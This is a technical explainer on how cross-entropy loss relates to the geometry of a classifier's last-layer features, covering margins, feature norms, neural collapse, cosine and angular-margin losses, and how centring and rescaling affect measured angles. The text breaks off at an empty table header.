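# Reading a classifier's feature space through the geometry of its cross-entropy loss

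## How a classifier turns features into a loss

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and picks one label from a fixed list. Typically, a long stack of layers turns the picture into a list of numbers, and one last layer computes a score for each label from those numbers. The list of numbers is a point in a space with one dimension per number, called the feature space. The lengths, distances and angles among such points make up the geometry of that space. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, depends on the points only through the last layer's scores, so one can rewrite the loss in terms of lengths, angles and margins.

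### From feature vector to loss

The *feature vector* h is the list of d numbers that enters the last layer for one input. For each of the K classes, the last layer has a *class weight* w, also a list of d numbers, and a *bias* b, a single number. The layer computes each class's raw score, or *logit*, by multiplying h and w entry by entry, summing the products, and adding b: logit = w · h + b.

In this example, a network sorts photos into cats, chickens and dogs. Its feature vectors have two coordinates (real ones often have hundreds), all biases are zero, and one photo produces h = (3, 4). If the class weight for cat is (0.2, 0.1), the cat logit is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.0. The weights in the table below are illustrative and reproduce the three logits of a worked example in the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*.

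| Class | Class weight | Logit | Exponential of logit | Probability | Loss if this is the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.2, 0.1) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 1.57 |
| Chicken | (0.2, 0.4) | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Dog | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 | 2.27 |

Logits can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are not probabilities. The *softmax* function converts them to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, here 13.09. The order of the classes stays the same, and chicken gets a probability of 69%.

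*Cross-entropy* for one example is then the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. If the photo shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is about six times as large. (The chapter gives 2.30 for the dog because it rounds the probability before taking the logarithm.) The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one, and it grows without bound as that probability approaches zero.

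The probabilities and the loss depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is exp(1.2), or about 3.3, times as probable.

Training lowers the loss in small steps against its slope. The slope with respect to a logit is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if the class is correct. For the chicken photo, the slopes are 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so a step raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two, cat about twice as much as dog. The loss also shapes the geometry of the features. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the feature vector is the sum of the class weight vectors, each multiplied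 by the slope for its class, so a step moves the feature vector along the chicken weight vector and against the cat and dog weight vectors.

The loss can keep falling after the answer is right. Doubling every class weight changes the logits to 2.0, 4.4 and 0.6, which raises the probability of chicken to 0.90 and lowers the loss to 0.11, although the predicted label is the same. *Softmax Regression* points out that if some setting of the last layer classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights and biases indefinitely brings the training loss toward zero without moving any boundary between classes. When an input's label is truly uncertain, the expected loss is lowest at a finite logit difference. For a blurry photo that is a shirt with probability 0.6 and a T-shirt with probability 0.4, the expected loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly those probabilities, which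 requires a logit difference of about 0.41.

With zero biases, doubling the feature vector has the same effect on the loss as doubling all the weights. *CCAR* (2026), a paper on robust representations, therefore describes cross-entropy training as under-determined with respect to feature magnitude. One cannot tell from a low loss alone whether the feature vectors are long, the weight vectors are long, or the directions are well placed, so one has to measure each separately.

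### Why the last layer

A classifier's last layer is linear, so it can be understood even though most practitioners and researchers regard trained networks as black boxes, as Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) remark in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Two classes tie wherever their logits are equal. For a linear layer, these points form a hyperplane, which is a line in the two-dimensional example. The hyperplanes divide the feature space into convex regions, one for each class that can have the highest logit. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* presents this picture alongside another, in which each class weight is a template for its class. In both pictures, the feature vector, the class weights and the biases determine the label and every probability exactly.

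This reading is exact only from the feature vector onward. ResNet152, one of the image classifiers that Papyan and colleagues trained, has 152 layers, and the reading covers only the last. The earlier layers determine whether a chicken photo lands at (3, 4) because of the beak or because of the farmyard behind it. Two networks could have identical last-layer geometry even if one relied on the beak and the other on the farmyard.

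Papyan and colleagues discuss theorems from 1990 and 2018 about the last layer, which describe the linear classifier that training should produce if the feature vectors are held fixed. In a deep network, training changes both the feature vectors and the class weights, so it is worth measuring how the two are arranged relative to each other, which the theorems leave largely open.

### The measures in plain words

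Some measures describe a single example, others describe a whole class or a pair of classes.

- The *logit margin* is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. It is the lead of the right runner over the nearest rival, and it turns negative when a rival is ahead. In the example it is 1.2 if the photo shows a chicken and −1.9 if it shows a dog.
- The *feature norm* is the Euclidean length of the feature vector. Draw an arrow from the origin to the point (3, 4) and its length is 5.
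- The *class mean* is the average feature vector of all examples of one class, the centre of gravity of a cloud of points.
- *Within-class spread* is how far feature vectors scatter around their own class mean, usually relative to the distances between class means. Picture how fuzzy each cloud is compared with the gaps between clouds.
- The *between-class angle* is the angle between two class means, or between two class weights, after *centring*, which means subtracting the average over all classes first. The picture is a wheel with one spoke per class and the hub at the middle of the classes.
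- The *terminal phase* is the part of training after the training error has reached practically zero. On a chart of the training run, the error curve lies flat at the bottom while the loss curve still slopes down.

Centring widens the angle between the cat and chicken weights in the example from 37 to 55 degrees. It does not change the predictions, because subtracting the same vector from every class weight changes every logit by the same amount. Papyan and colleagues define the start of the terminal phase as 99.9% training accuracy on most datasets and 99.6% on ImageNet, a large photo collection, because wrongly labelled images can keep a network from reaching 100%.

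*Neural collapse* is a pattern that appears late in training and combines several of these measures. Within-class spread shrinks towards zero, the centred class means approach a simplex arrangement, the class weights line up with those means, and the network comes to give each input the label of the nearest class mean. A simplex arrangement is a set of K vectors of equal length in which every pair has a cosine of −1/(K−1), the widest separation that all pairs can have at once.

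For three classes, the arrangement is a flat star with 120 degrees between its arms. For ten classes, every angle is about 96 degrees, and the angles approach 90 degrees as the number of classes grows. The arrangement needs at least K−1 coordinates for K classes. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on controlling collapse during training, mentions recent work on the different configurations that arise when classes moderately outnumber coordinates.

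### From margin losses to neural collapse

Interest in this geometry grew out of recognition tasks, especially face recognition, where a system often has to compare people who were not in its training data. Early methods trained on pairs or triplets of images, drawing images of the same person together and pushing others apart, but the number of possible pairs and triplets grows steeply with the size of the dataset. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the softmax loss itself. They wrote each logit as two lengths times the cosine of an angle and multiplied the correct class's angle by a whole number, so that a feature vector had to lie closer to its class weight to reach the same loss. Also in 2016, Wen, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, added a second term,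 center loss, which penalises the distance between a feature vector and the centre of its class. They reported state-of-the-art accuracy on several face benchmarks. ArcFace, which adds a margin to the angle, followed in 2019. This work assumed that plain softmax loss "does not explicitly encourage" compact and well-separated classes, as Liu and colleagues put it. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues reported such classes in networks after prolonged training with plain cross-entropy. The two claims are compatible, because a loss can favour an arrangement without containing a term for it. Kothapalli (2022), in the review *Neural Collapse*, considers it novel that ordinary networks reach this pattern with no explicit constraint on their structure.

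### Three questions to keep apart

A measurement of feature geometry can describe the features, predict the network's behaviour, or help explain what causes that behaviour. Each use needs different evidence, and writers do not always say when they switch from one to another.

Running a dataset through the network and computing the measures is enough to show what the features look like for that network, dataset and stage of training. Theory can make the result less surprising, for instance by proving that a simplex arrangement minimises a certain loss. Many such proofs use an *unconstrained features model*, which treats the feature vectors as free variables and leaves out the inputs and the earlier layers. *CÆNL* notes that this approach precisely links an objective to its best geometry but does not model how a real, finite network learns its features. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026)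 is similarly cautious about what follows for accuracy on new inputs, and calls neural collapse "a suggestive regularity", not a derivation of generalisation.

*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses last-layer geometry to decide which test cases to examine first, with the class weights standing in for the class means. This substitution is reasonable to the extent that the weights and means have aligned in the network under test, which one can check. The ranking doesn't have to explain why the network errs, but it does have to reveal errors sooner than a ranking that takes less computation, such as one by highest softmax probability.

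Testing whether the geometry causes the behaviour requires changing the geometry and observing what happens. *Latent Point Collapse* (2023) does this with a strong penalty on the features that enter the last layer. Working against the pull of cross-entropy, the penalty draws each class into a single point, and the paper reports large gains in robustness to changes in the input. However, the method also enforces Lipschitz continuity, which limits how far the network's output can move for a given change in its input. This limit could improve robustness however the classes are arranged. Attributing the gains to the collapse would require a comparison that keeps the limit fixed and changes only the within-class spread.

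## Splitting one example's loss into length, angle and margin

A dot product equals two lengths times a cosine, so a logit splits into parts that one can measure separately. Write ‖w_j‖ for the length of class j's weight, ‖h‖ for the feature norm, θ_j for the angle between the two vectors and b_j for the bias. The logit z_j is then

z_j = ‖w_j‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_j + b_j

The feature norm depends only on the example, the weight length and bias depend only on the class, and the angle depends on both. Liu and colleagues use this form without the bias and report that leaving it out makes almost no difference to performance.

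### Pull, push and margin

Let y be the correct class. The logarithm in the loss turns the softmax division into a subtraction:

loss = −z_y + log(exp z_1 + … + exp z_K)

The term −z_y pulls the feature vector towards the correct class's weight vector. The other term, the *log-sum-exp* of the logits, is a smoothed maximum that exceeds the largest logit by at most log K. It pushes the feature vector away from the probability-weighted average of all the class weight vectors, including the correct one. As the correct class's probability approaches one, this average approaches the correct weight vector and the push cancels the pull. Yuan, Yang and Zhang (2017), in *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization*, conclude from this that an example classified correctly with high confidence stops contributing to its own representation.

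Moving z_y inside the logarithm leaves only differences between logits:

loss = log(1 + the sum, over every wrong class j, of exp(−(z_y − z_j)))

*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) uses this form and calls each difference a pairwise margin. The smallest of them is the logit margin m. The sum has K−1 terms, none of them exceeds e^−m, and the leading rival's term equals it. Hence

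log(1 + e^−m) ≤ loss ≤ log(1 + (K−1)e^−m)

The loss's position within these bounds depends on how the wrong-class probability is split among the rivals. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (Korbit and Zanon, 2026) merges all wrong classes into a single competitor whose logit is the log-sum-exp of their logits. The loss is then exactly log(1 + e^s), where s is the merged competitor's logit minus the correct class's logit. In terms of the margin m, e^s is e^−m divided by the leading rival's share of the wrong-class probability. The loss is therefore near the lower bound when the leading rival has nearly all of that probability, and equals the upper bound when all wrong classes tie. The paper also defines an effective number of competitors, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, or about k when k wrong classes split the probability evenly. This number is useful to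 report with the margin, which doesn't show how many rivals are close.

With many classes, the margin leaves a wide range of possible losses. For 1,000 classes and a margin of 3, the loss can lie anywhere between 0.05 and 3.93. The loss also only partly determines whether the predicted label is correct. A loss below log 2, or 0.69, guarantees a correct label, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. A loss above log K, or 6.91 for 1,000 classes, guarantees a wrong one. Between these two values, the label may be right or wrong.

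### Three classes in a plane

In this example, three class weights of length 1 are spaced 120° apart in a plane, and there are no biases. The feature vector starts out aligned with the correct class's weight and rotates towards one of the other two, so when it is 50° from the correct weight, it is 70° from that other weight.

| Feature norm | Angle to correct weight | Correct logit | Largest rival logit | Margin | Bounds on the loss | Loss |
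|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0° | 4.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 | 0.002 to 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 50° | 2.57 | 1.37 | 1.20 | 0.263 to 0.470 | 0.264 |
| 12 | 50° | 7.71 | 4.10 | 3.61 | 0.027 to 0.053 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 70° | 1.37 | 2.57 | −1.20 | 1.47 to 2.04 | 1.47 |
| 12 | 70° | 4.10 | 7.71 | −3.61 | 3.64 to 4.32 | 3.64 |

At 0° the two rivals tie, so the loss equals its upper bound. At the other angles one rival holds almost all of the wrong-class probability, and the loss stays close to the lower bound.

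Tripling the norm triples the margin, whether the margin is positive or negative. At 50° this cuts the loss to about a tenth of its value, and at 70°, where the prediction is wrong, it raises the loss from 1.47 to 3.64. The predicted label switches at 60° for every norm, so the norm affects the classifier's confidence but not its prediction.

That rule depends on equal weight lengths and equal biases. Liu and colleagues point out that a class with a longer weight is normally assigned feature vectors over a wider range of angles. If the correct class's weight in the example had length 2, the boundary would move from 60° to about 71°, and the feature vector at 70° would be classified correctly. Unequal biases also break the rule. As a feature vector's norm approaches zero, its logits approach the biases, so the biases determine the label of a very short feature vector, and lengthening such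 a vector can change its label.

### When a longer feature vector lowers the loss

To find the effect of length alone, hold the direction of h fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to ‖h‖. Let a_j = w_j · h be the logit without its bias, and p_j the predicted probability of class j. The slope is

(p_1 a_1 + … + p_K a_K − a_y) / ‖h‖

Lengthening h therefore lowers the loss exactly when the correct logit exceeds the probability-weighted average of all the logits, with the bias subtracted from each logit. Yuan and colleagues, who drop the biases, prove that this always holds for a correctly classified example. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) adds that, for a positive margin m, the slope times the norm is at most −(1 − p_y)m. In the example with norm 4 at 50°, the slope can therefore be at most −0.070, and it is −0.071. At norm 12 the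 slope is only −0.008, because the correct class already has 97% of the probability.

Without biases, lengthening the feature vector h of a correctly classified example always lowers its loss, but it can also lower the loss of a misclassified one. At 70° the predicted label is wrong at every norm, yet the loss falls from 1.10 at norm zero to 0.96 at a norm of about 0.9, because the third class, on the far side of the plane, loses probability faster than the winning rival gains it. Beyond that norm the loss rises. With biases, an example can be classified correctly because of its class's bias even though its bias-free logit trails the rival's, and lengthening h then raises its loss.

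The slope along the norm also shows how a training step divides between turning and stretching h. At norm 4 and 50°, the gradient's sideways component is 0.394, more than five times the outward component, so a small step against the gradient mostly turns h towards the correct weight. At 0° the sideways component is zero, and the step only stretches h. These steps act on h directly, whereas real training changes the network's parameters, usually with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. How far norms grow in practice therefore has to be measured.

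Yuan and colleagues tried to increase the norm further by adding a penalty on short feature vectors when training a small network on handwritten digits. The penalty applied only to correctly classified examples. The average norm rose from 317 to 489 and accuracy from 88.6% to 89.4%. In a network without biases, lengthening the feature vectors after training would not change any predicted label, so a gain in accuracy there must come from the penalty's effect on their directions during training.

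### What cross-entropy leaves free

The loss depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't change when h moves in a way that changes all logits equally or not at all. In a layer with 512 coordinates and 10 classes, the differences between the class weights span at most nine dimensions, which leaves at least 503 independent directions in which the loss is flat.

A feature component at right angles to all the class weights can change the norm and the angles without changing the loss. For example, adding such a component of length 3 to the feature vector with norm 4 at 50° raises the norm to 5 and widens the angle to the correct weight to 59°, but every logit stays the same and the loss is still 0.264. A long feature vector therefore does not necessarily mean a confident prediction, and two networks with different angles can have identical losses.

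For the same reason, a low loss does not by itself determine the distances between feature vectors. Das and Chaudhuri (2019), in *On the Separability of Classes with the Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, derive the distance between two examples after multiplication by the matrix of weight differences, assuming that examples of the same class divide their wrong-class probability in the same proportions. To obtain distances in the feature space itself, they also assume that the entries of the matrix are independent Gaussian random numbers. They concede that this is "not perfectly valid", and trained class weights arranged in a simplex are not independent.

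The common level of the logits is also free, as a comparison with *binary cross-entropy* makes clear. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the K answers:

binary loss = log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + the sum, over every wrong class j, of log(1 + exp(z_j))

Binary cross-entropy is low when the correct logit is well above zero and all the others are well below it. For the feature vector with norm 4 at 50°, the logits are 2.57, 1.37 and −3.94. Cross-entropy is 0.264, but binary cross-entropy is 1.69, mostly because an incorrect class has the positive logit 1.37. Lowering all three biases by 2 reduces binary cross-entropy to 0.88 and leaves cross-entropy unchanged.

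Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, tested how this freedom affects training. They trained 60 image classifiers on handwritten digits, half with cross-entropy and half with binary cross-entropy, varying the initial biases and the weight decay on them. Without weight decay on the biases, the final biases in the cross-entropy networks depended almost entirely on their starting values, anywhere from 0 to 10. The bias-free logits still settled near 5.64 for the correct class and −0.63 for the others, as expected for a simplex arrangement of ten classes, in which each wrong logit is minus one ninth of the correct one. In the binary cross-entropy networks, the biases moved to values that separated correct from wrong logits.

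The level of the logits matters when comparing them across examples. Suppose one image has a correct logit of 9 and one wrong logit of 7, and another has 2 and 0. Both are classified correctly with a cross-entropy of 0.127, but no single threshold puts both correct logits above both wrong ones. Li and colleagues measure this with "uniform accuracy", which tests the logits of all images against one shared threshold. After fine-tuning a ResNet50 on ImageNet, they report uniform accuracy of 34.5% with cross-entropy and 66.9% with binary cross-entropy, while ordinary accuracy was 76.7% and 77.1%. Only binary cross-entropy constrains the level, which affects uniform accuracy but not ordinary accuracy.

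### Fixing the length

If length only scales confidence, one can remove it from the loss. *Cosine losses* divide h and each class weight by its length, which makes the logits cosines between −1 and 1, and then multiply all the logits by one number, the *scale*. Many papers write this as division by a *temperature*, which is one over the scale. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) shows that when feature vectors are aligned with class weights of length 1, the loss depends on temperature and feature norm only through their ratio. A fixed scale therefore has the same effect as a feature norm that is the same for all examples.

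The scale sets a floor under the loss. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, prove that for scale γ and equally frequent classes the average cross-entropy cannot fall below

log(1 + (K−1) exp(−γK/(K−1)))

The proof uses the unconstrained features model and needs at least K−1 coordinates. The expression is the upper margin bound with m = γK/(K−1), the margin in a simplex arrangement when each feature vector points in the same direction as its class weight. With γ = 4 and three classes, it equals 0.005, the loss at 0° in the example. The minimum loss is the same for any bias shared by all classes. Binary cross-entropy is minimized by the same arrangement, but only at one specific bias, which is −1.36 in the three-class example.

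When there are many classes, a small scale keeps the loss high. With 1,000 classes and a scale of 1, even a perfect arrangement gives the correct class a probability of only 0.3%. The gradient also degrades, because the predicted probabilities are nearly uniform wherever the feature vector lies, so every example gets almost the same push. Kobayashi, in *Temperature in Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet at several fixed scales and got 17.5% accuracy at a scale of 1, 69.0% at 5 and 77.8% at 20, against 77.1% for the ordinary softmax loss. If the scale is trainable, increasing it lowers the loss once most examples are correct, just as increasing the norm would. Kobayashi's trainable scale grew to about 121, with accuracy at 75.5%.

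A large scale causes a different problem, with little effect on accuracy: the gradient fades before the directions are in place. For ten classes at a scale of 16, a cosine lead of 0.43 over every rival already brings the loss below 0.01, although the best possible lead is 1.11. In the 2026 experiments of Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, training accuracy was practically 100% and test accuracy was 79% at scales of both 2 and 16. Yet the average cosine between training images of the same class was about 1.00 at a scale of 2 and only 0.72 at 16. In their experiments on handwritten digits, cross-entropy took 31 passes through the data at a scale of 5 to bring every cosine within 0.0035 of its ideal value, and 2,083 passes at 9.5. Binary cross-entropy took 83 at a scale of 10. More training would presumably close much of the gap in the cosines, so a loose arrangement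 at a large scale may only mean that training stopped early.

### Requiring a smaller angle

*Angular-margin losses* make feature directions cluster more tightly by lowering the correct class's score during training. *ExpFace* (2025) compares three classic versions from face recognition. SphereFace multiplies the angle to the correct class by a number m (not the logit margin here), as the loss of Liu and colleagues does. CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine of that angle, and ArcFace adds a constant to the angle itself. All three require a smaller angle to reach the same loss.

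In the three-class example, doubling the angle moves the training boundary from 60° to 40°, where twice the angle to the correct weight equals the angle to the rival weight. The rival's region starts at 80°, which leaves a 40° gap between the two classes. This matches Liu and colleagues' formula for weights of equal length, in which the gap is (m−1)/(m+1) times the angle between the two class weights. Adding 20° to the angle would instead place the boundary at 50°, and subtracting 0.3 from the cosine would place it there too, to within a fraction of a degree.

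The feature vector with norm 4 at 50° now counts as an error in training. Its correct logit drops from 2.57 to −0.69, and its loss rises from 0.264 to 2.19. Returning the loss to 0.264 at the same norm requires reducing the angle to about 34°. At 50°, the ordinary logits still give the right label with a margin of 1.20. For a network trained this way, one therefore has to recompute the logits without the handicap before reading margins or comparing losses with another network's.

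## Choosing the layer, the data and the coordinates

The angle between two class means depends on the layer, the images and the origin used to compute it, so two people who choose these differently can report different geometry for the same trained network.

### From the network to a set of feature vectors

The vector to record is the exact input to the final linear layer, normally taken after the last activation function and after pooling, which averages each feature over the positions in the image. Before pooling, each position has its own vector, and before the activation, a vector can contain negative entries that never reach the final layer. A simple check is to recompute the logits from the recorded vectors and compare them with the network's output.

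Some training methods produce more than one layer of features that could be analysed. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, discuss supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together at the output of an extra block called a projection head. The standard procedure then discards the head and fits a linear classifier to the vectors that were the head's input. Tight clusters at the head's output are therefore weak evidence of tight clusters in the vectors the classifier uses.

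The next step is to switch the network to evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout sets random features to zero, and batch normalisation rescales each feature using the images in the batch. Both make a photo's feature vector vary from pass to pass, and that variation would count as within-class spread. Random crops and flips have the same effect. Papyan and colleagues trained without such augmentation and removed dropout from their networks.

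Whether to use training or held-out images depends on the question. Neural collapse describes the features of training images, so Papyan and colleagues computed class means and covariances from those. To test the nearest-mean rule, they compared the feature vectors of test images with the training means. The spread of held-out features has to be measured separately, because it can stay large while the training clusters shrink.

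It is better to measure at several points in training, because a single checkpoint can't show a trend. Even late in training, the measures level off above their ideal values. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore judge a value against its level at initialisation and the lowest level reached by any of the roughly 3,900 small image classifiers they trained for *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*. Matching checkpoints by training loss does not make them comparable. Two of their runs that differed only in momentum, an optimiser setting, reached almost the same loss with clearly different geometry.

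Estimating the average squared distance to a class mean takes few examples per class, but estimating a covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction, takes many. Papyan and colleagues used 5,000 examples per class for handwritten digits and 600 for ImageNet. A ResNet152 has 2,048 feature coordinates, but the covariance of one ImageNet class, estimated from 600 images, has variance in at most 599 directions. At least 1,449 directions therefore appear to have none, and the matrix has no inverse. Pooling each image's deviation from its own class mean across all 1,000 classes solves this, provided that the classes scatter in similar ways.

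Having more examples than coordinates is not enough to make the inverse of the covariance matrix reliable. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are four examples per coordinate, the estimated variances along the principal axes run from about 0.25 to 2.25. Inverting the matrix gives the most weight to the directions whose variance was underestimated. This error depends on the sample size, so a fair comparison of training and held-out images uses the same number per class for both.

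Finally, it is worth training several networks from different random seeds to estimate how much each measure varies between them. The curves from Papyan and colleagues can't provide this estimate. They trained 480 networks, but these differed in dataset, architecture and learning rate, and for each dataset and architecture they selected the learning rate with the best final test error. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, used five runs per dataset for their ResNet18 experiments. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about 35%, and with ten by about 24%.

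It is better to compute each measure within each network and then average the results over seeds, because averaging the feature vectors themselves would mix unrelated coordinates. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that the representations of networks trained independently on the same data differ largely by an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection of the feature space).

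### Why ReLU features need centring

ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Two vectors without negative entries have a dot product of at least zero, so they cannot be more than 90° apart, whereas a simplex arrangement requires more than 90°. Usually they are much closer, because they share a positive average. For example, two long vectors of independent random numbers from a bell curve centered on zero are close to 90° apart, but after ReLU their expected cosine is about 0.32, which corresponds to 71°.

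The effect grows stronger with depth. *Mind the Gap* (2022) proves that in wide layers with random weights, a linear step followed by ReLU very probably raises the cosine between two inputs. It also reports that the average cosine often approaches one in deep networks. Small raw angles can therefore exist before any training, so they don't show that a network confuses its classes.

Subtracting the average of the class means from each one removes the component they share. Suppose three class means are (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), which are 90° apart. Adding 1 to every coordinate reduces the angles to 66°, and adding 5 instead reduces them to 29°. After subtracting the average, the angles are 120° in all three cases.

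This example is close to what theory predicts for ReLU features. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) derives class means at right angles to one another for two-layer networks on suitably separated data, and notes that such means, if equal in length, form a simplex arrangement after the global mean is subtracted. But a simplex arrangement after centring does not imply that the original means were at right angles, because centred vectors do not reveal which vector was subtracted, as *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* (2023) points out. For this reason, it is worth reporting the length of the subtracted mean along with the centred angles.

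With unequal class sizes, the average over classes differs from the average over images. For 900 cats and 100 dogs, the average over classes lies halfway between the dog and cat means, while the average over images lies nine tenths of the way from the dog mean to the cat mean. Subtracting the average over images would make the centred dog mean nine times as long as the centred cat mean, purely because there are fewer dogs.

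Centring the features moves the origin, and the biases have to absorb the move if the logits are to stay the same. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) writes the identity with W for the matrix of class weights and h_G for the global mean:

W h + b = W(h − h_G) + (W h_G + b)

The term in the last bracket is the new bias. Centring the features but keeping the old biases changes the logits, and possibly the predicted labels. Using the centred vectors for angles and the original ones for margins avoids this problem.

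### Shifting and rescaling the weights

The class weights need centring for a stronger reason, which is that adding the same vector to all of them changes no probability. In the earlier three-class example, the weights have length 1 and are 120° apart. Adding (3, 0), a vector along the first weight, changes the angles between the weights to 19°, 19° and 38° and their lengths to 4.0, 2.6 and 2.6. Zhou and Klindt (2026) remove this freedom by centring the weights at the start of their analysis in *Complete or Sparse*.

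Papyan and colleagues measured cosines between uncentred weights, which is harmless if the weights sum to about zero. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the gradient of the loss never changes the sum of the class weights, so under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) only weight decay shrinks it, and does so exponentially. With Papyan and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 0.05 would shrink the sum almost to zero by the end of training, but a rate of 0.001 would leave 78% of it.

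Optimisers that rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately can make the sum grow, and it did grow in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with one of them, AdamW. Their alignment measure is the distance between the uncentred weights and the centred class means, after scaling both matrices to total length 1. If the centred weights matched the means perfectly, this distance would be 0 without a common vector and 0.77 with one that made up half of the weights' total squared length. A poor alignment score can therefore come partly from a vector that doesn't affect any prediction.

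The scale of the features is also arbitrary. Multiplying all feature vectors by 10 and dividing all class weights by 10 leaves every logit unchanged, so a feature norm of 50 in one network and 5 in another doesn't show which network is more confident. Koromilas and colleagues point out that weight decay on the classifier alone favours longer features, because the weights can then shrink without increasing the loss. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between two inputs' feature norms within one network. To compare networks, one can use margins, or multiply the feature norm by a typical length of the centred class weights.

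### Stretching the feature space

Rescaling is one example of an invertible linear map. Any such map of the features leaves the logits unchanged if the class weights undergo the inverse map (for row vectors of weights, multiplication by the inverse matrix on the right). For example, the map diag(1, 10) multiplies the second coordinate by 10. The feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90° apart, become (1, 10) and (1, −10). The cosine between them is then (1 − 100)/101, or about −0.98, which corresponds to an angle of about 169°.

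If a map multiplies the second coordinate of every feature vector by 10, dividing the second coordinate of each class weight by 10 keeps the scores the same. For example, a class weight of (2, 3) gives the vector (1, 1) a score of 5 before the bias is added. After both changes, the weight (2, 0.3) gives the vector (1, 10) the same score.

If the class weights were also (1, 1) and (1, −1), the angle between them closes from 90° to 11° while the angle between the features opens. Each feature vector used to point exactly along its class weight and is now 79° away from it. Every probability is still the same. A ReLU network can make this change with its own parameters, by multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. (The vector with a negative entry would then be a centred one.)

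Two theoretical results suggest that there is little freedom beyond this. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives conditions under which learned features are determined up to an invertible linear map. Zhou and Klindt prove a similar result for classifiers when the true label probabilities are a softmax of linear scores. At the lowest possible loss, and with enough feature coordinates, the part of the features that affects the logits is a linear function of the variables behind the data. The loss does not constrain the rest of the features.

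### Are the angles arbitrary?

One can object that an angle that moves from 90° to 169° without changing any prediction measures only the coordinate system. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) recounts a similar argument from research on comparing networks, where some researchers want similarity measures to ignore every invertible linear map because a following linear layer can undo it.

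Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reply that invertible linear maps can affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns next. They also found that networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components, and hence similar distances between examples. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps is also useless when there are at least as many coordinates as examples, because it gives every full-rank set of feature vectors the same score. An invertible linear map can turn any such set into any other.

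Weight decay helps select the coordinates. Suppose training penalises the squared entries of both features and class weights, as the unconstrained features model usually does. In the example, the squared entries of the two feature vectors and two class weights sum to 8. After the stretch they sum to 204, so the penalty rules out the stretched version even though its cross-entropy loss is the same. Once the penalty is at its minimum, only orthogonal transformations can be applied without increasing it, and these preserve every length and angle. Real networks usually penalise the parameters of earlier layers instead of the features, which also limits the stretching of ReLU units but gives a different scale.

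Normalisation can also narrow the choice of coordinates. Koromilas and colleagues use cosine losses, which remove the freedom of scale. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) includes a proof in which class vectors of length 1, if varied enough, reduce the remaining linear map to an orthogonal one. Batch normalisation fixes less than it seems to, because it usually ends by multiplying each feature by a trainable number.

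The reply justifies comparing angles between networks with the same architecture and training recipe. Across recipes, the angles may differ because of the weight decay or the optimiser, without any effect on what the networks predict. Feature angles alone also can't explain a label, since the stretched network gives the same labels with different angles. The angles matter directly when another system uses distances in the feature space, such as an image search by cosine similarity. To test how much a finding depends on the coordinates, one can multiply each feature by a random positive number, undo this in the weights, and repeat the measurement.

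### What each measure survives

The table lists five changes that leave all probabilities unchanged. Moving the feature origin includes correcting the biases to compensate, and the last three changes include the inverse change to the weights. Within-class spread here is Papyan and colleagues' measure, tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, where Σ_W is the covariance of feature vectors around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and the dagger marks an inverse restricted to the directions in which the class means differ.

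This measure is invariant under all invertible linear maps only if the class means vary in all d directions, which requires more classes than coordinates. Suppose two classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and scatter only along the second coordinate, with variance 1. The measure is then 0. Adding the first coordinate to the second moves the means to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and raises the measure to 0.125.

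| Measure | Same vector added to all class weights | Feature origin moved | Features rescaled by one constant | Features rotated | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
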